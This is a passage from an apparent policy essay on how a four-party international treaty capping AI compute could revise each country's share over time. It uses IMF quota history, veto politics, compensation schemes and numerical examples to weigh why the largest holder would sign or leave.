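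The parties can keep most of this benefit by negotiating a package and letting each part take effect separately. A might give up 3 units in return for stricter inspections, with each change starting on its own date. A would then have to trust B not to take the units and obstruct the inspections. In 2010 the United States wanted the parts tied together to protect its veto. Separate votes would remove that reason for tying them, but not the general problem of trust.

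Some conditions tie a change in shares to another agreement without saying so. According to IANS, the United States held in October 2026 that any realignment should follow from a new formula. G20 Brazil had warned two years earlier that agreeing on a formula would add a step before shares could change. If the compute-cap treaty already contained a formula, the four parties could skip that step at each review.

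### Paying the losers

Countries that lost quota share in past IMF reviews were not paid for it, but some won other concessions. The US Congress secured the end of an IMF lending rule before it let the 2010 reform proceed. The Center for Global Development thinks a "grand bargain" on quotas might have to address the concerns of the countries giving up power. INET proposes a similar bargain for the World Bank, in which China would contribute regularly to the Bank's fund for the poorest countries in exchange for more votes.

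B, C and D could pay A for the units they gain. If the cap equalled the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI estimated, one unit would be worth about $5.3 billion at the 2025 price for chips. A's first 3 units would cost about $16 billion, of which B would owe $12.8 billion. In return for this large sum, B would get permission to use a great deal of compute.

Paying A would mean that the others buy back some of the 60 units it got largely by building first. Governments that expected such payments before the treaty existed would have another reason to rush to buy chips. D might also be unable to pay. The parties could reduce these problems by exempting D and compensating A only for chips it had to switch off early. There would be few of these under the one-fifth rule, because most of the change could happen as A's chips wore out.

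### Why would A sign?

These rules need A's agreement at the start, when A could demand a permanent veto instead. According to an IMF history, the United States had a veto from the Fund's first days with only a third of the votes. A starts with nearly twice that share.

Uncertainty about the future gives A some reason to be flexible, but probably not enough. Suppose the original shares match the indicator, and A expects its indicator to end up at either 45 or 70. A fixed share gives it 60 in both cases. A would expect more on average from an automatic rule that eventually closed the whole gap only if it thought 70 had a better than 60 percent chance. A country that already has most of the compute has more room to fall than to rise, so it is unlikely to be that confident.

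A fixed share could also disappoint A. If its indicator rose to 70 and every revision needed 85 percent of the vote, B could block the extra 10 units. The automatic rule would give A its increases without B's agreement. This may appeal to an American government that expects to extend its lead over China, since some forecasts show China's share falling, though others show it rising. The parties could make signing easier by starting the adjustments ten years after the treaty took effect, when none of the negotiators was likely to still be in office.

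A stronger reason is that a cap without B would be worth little to A. A can offer B more compute immediately or a rule that raises its share over time. Suppose the indicator already gave B 32 percent when negotiations began. If B started with 20 units and gained one-fifth of the remaining gap every five years, it would average 23.9 units over the first 25 years. A fixed share of about 24 units would give B the same average, so A could use either offer to get B to sign. B might prefer the fixed share because it would get the units immediately, while A might prefer the slow rule because it could keep most of its chips for longer.

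There is some precedent for using shares to secure a country's participation. The Bretton Woods Committee quotes a remark from the time of the IMF's founding that trade alone didn't justify giving China a larger quota than India, but "if we are going to beat Japan we have got to keep China happy". China got the larger quota. But the founders secured its participation with a generous first share, not a promise to revise shares automatically. Britain, China and the others accepted rules that let the United States block every later revision, presumably because the IMF was still worth joining.

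B would have more bargaining power than China did in 1944 if it could ruin the cap by staying out. C and D may not have that leverage, and A and B could design the rules to suit themselves. A revision rule that the two largest holders liked might well leave C's and D's shares unchanged for a long time. C and D could improve their position by negotiating together, especially if one of them controlled equipment or chips that A needed.

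Even after signing, A could leave if it disliked the results. An IMF member that objects to a quota change does not need to withdraw, because it can vote against the change or withhold consent. An automatic rule removes both options. If A expected to fall towards 45 units, its government might conclude that it could stop the adjustment only by leaving with 60. Colodenco and colleagues call a full application of the IMF formula a "non-starter" because it would end the American veto, and members would still vote on that proposal, unlike an automatic adjustment.

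The parties could leave A a limited way to object. They might guarantee it 50 units, or let each party postpone one adjustment in every three. With those postponements, A would have 51.1 units after six reviews instead of 48.9, which is a small concession to keep it in the treaty. But B would have to wait longer, and it could threaten to leave too. If B's indicator is rising quickly, there may be no pace of adjustment that both would accept.
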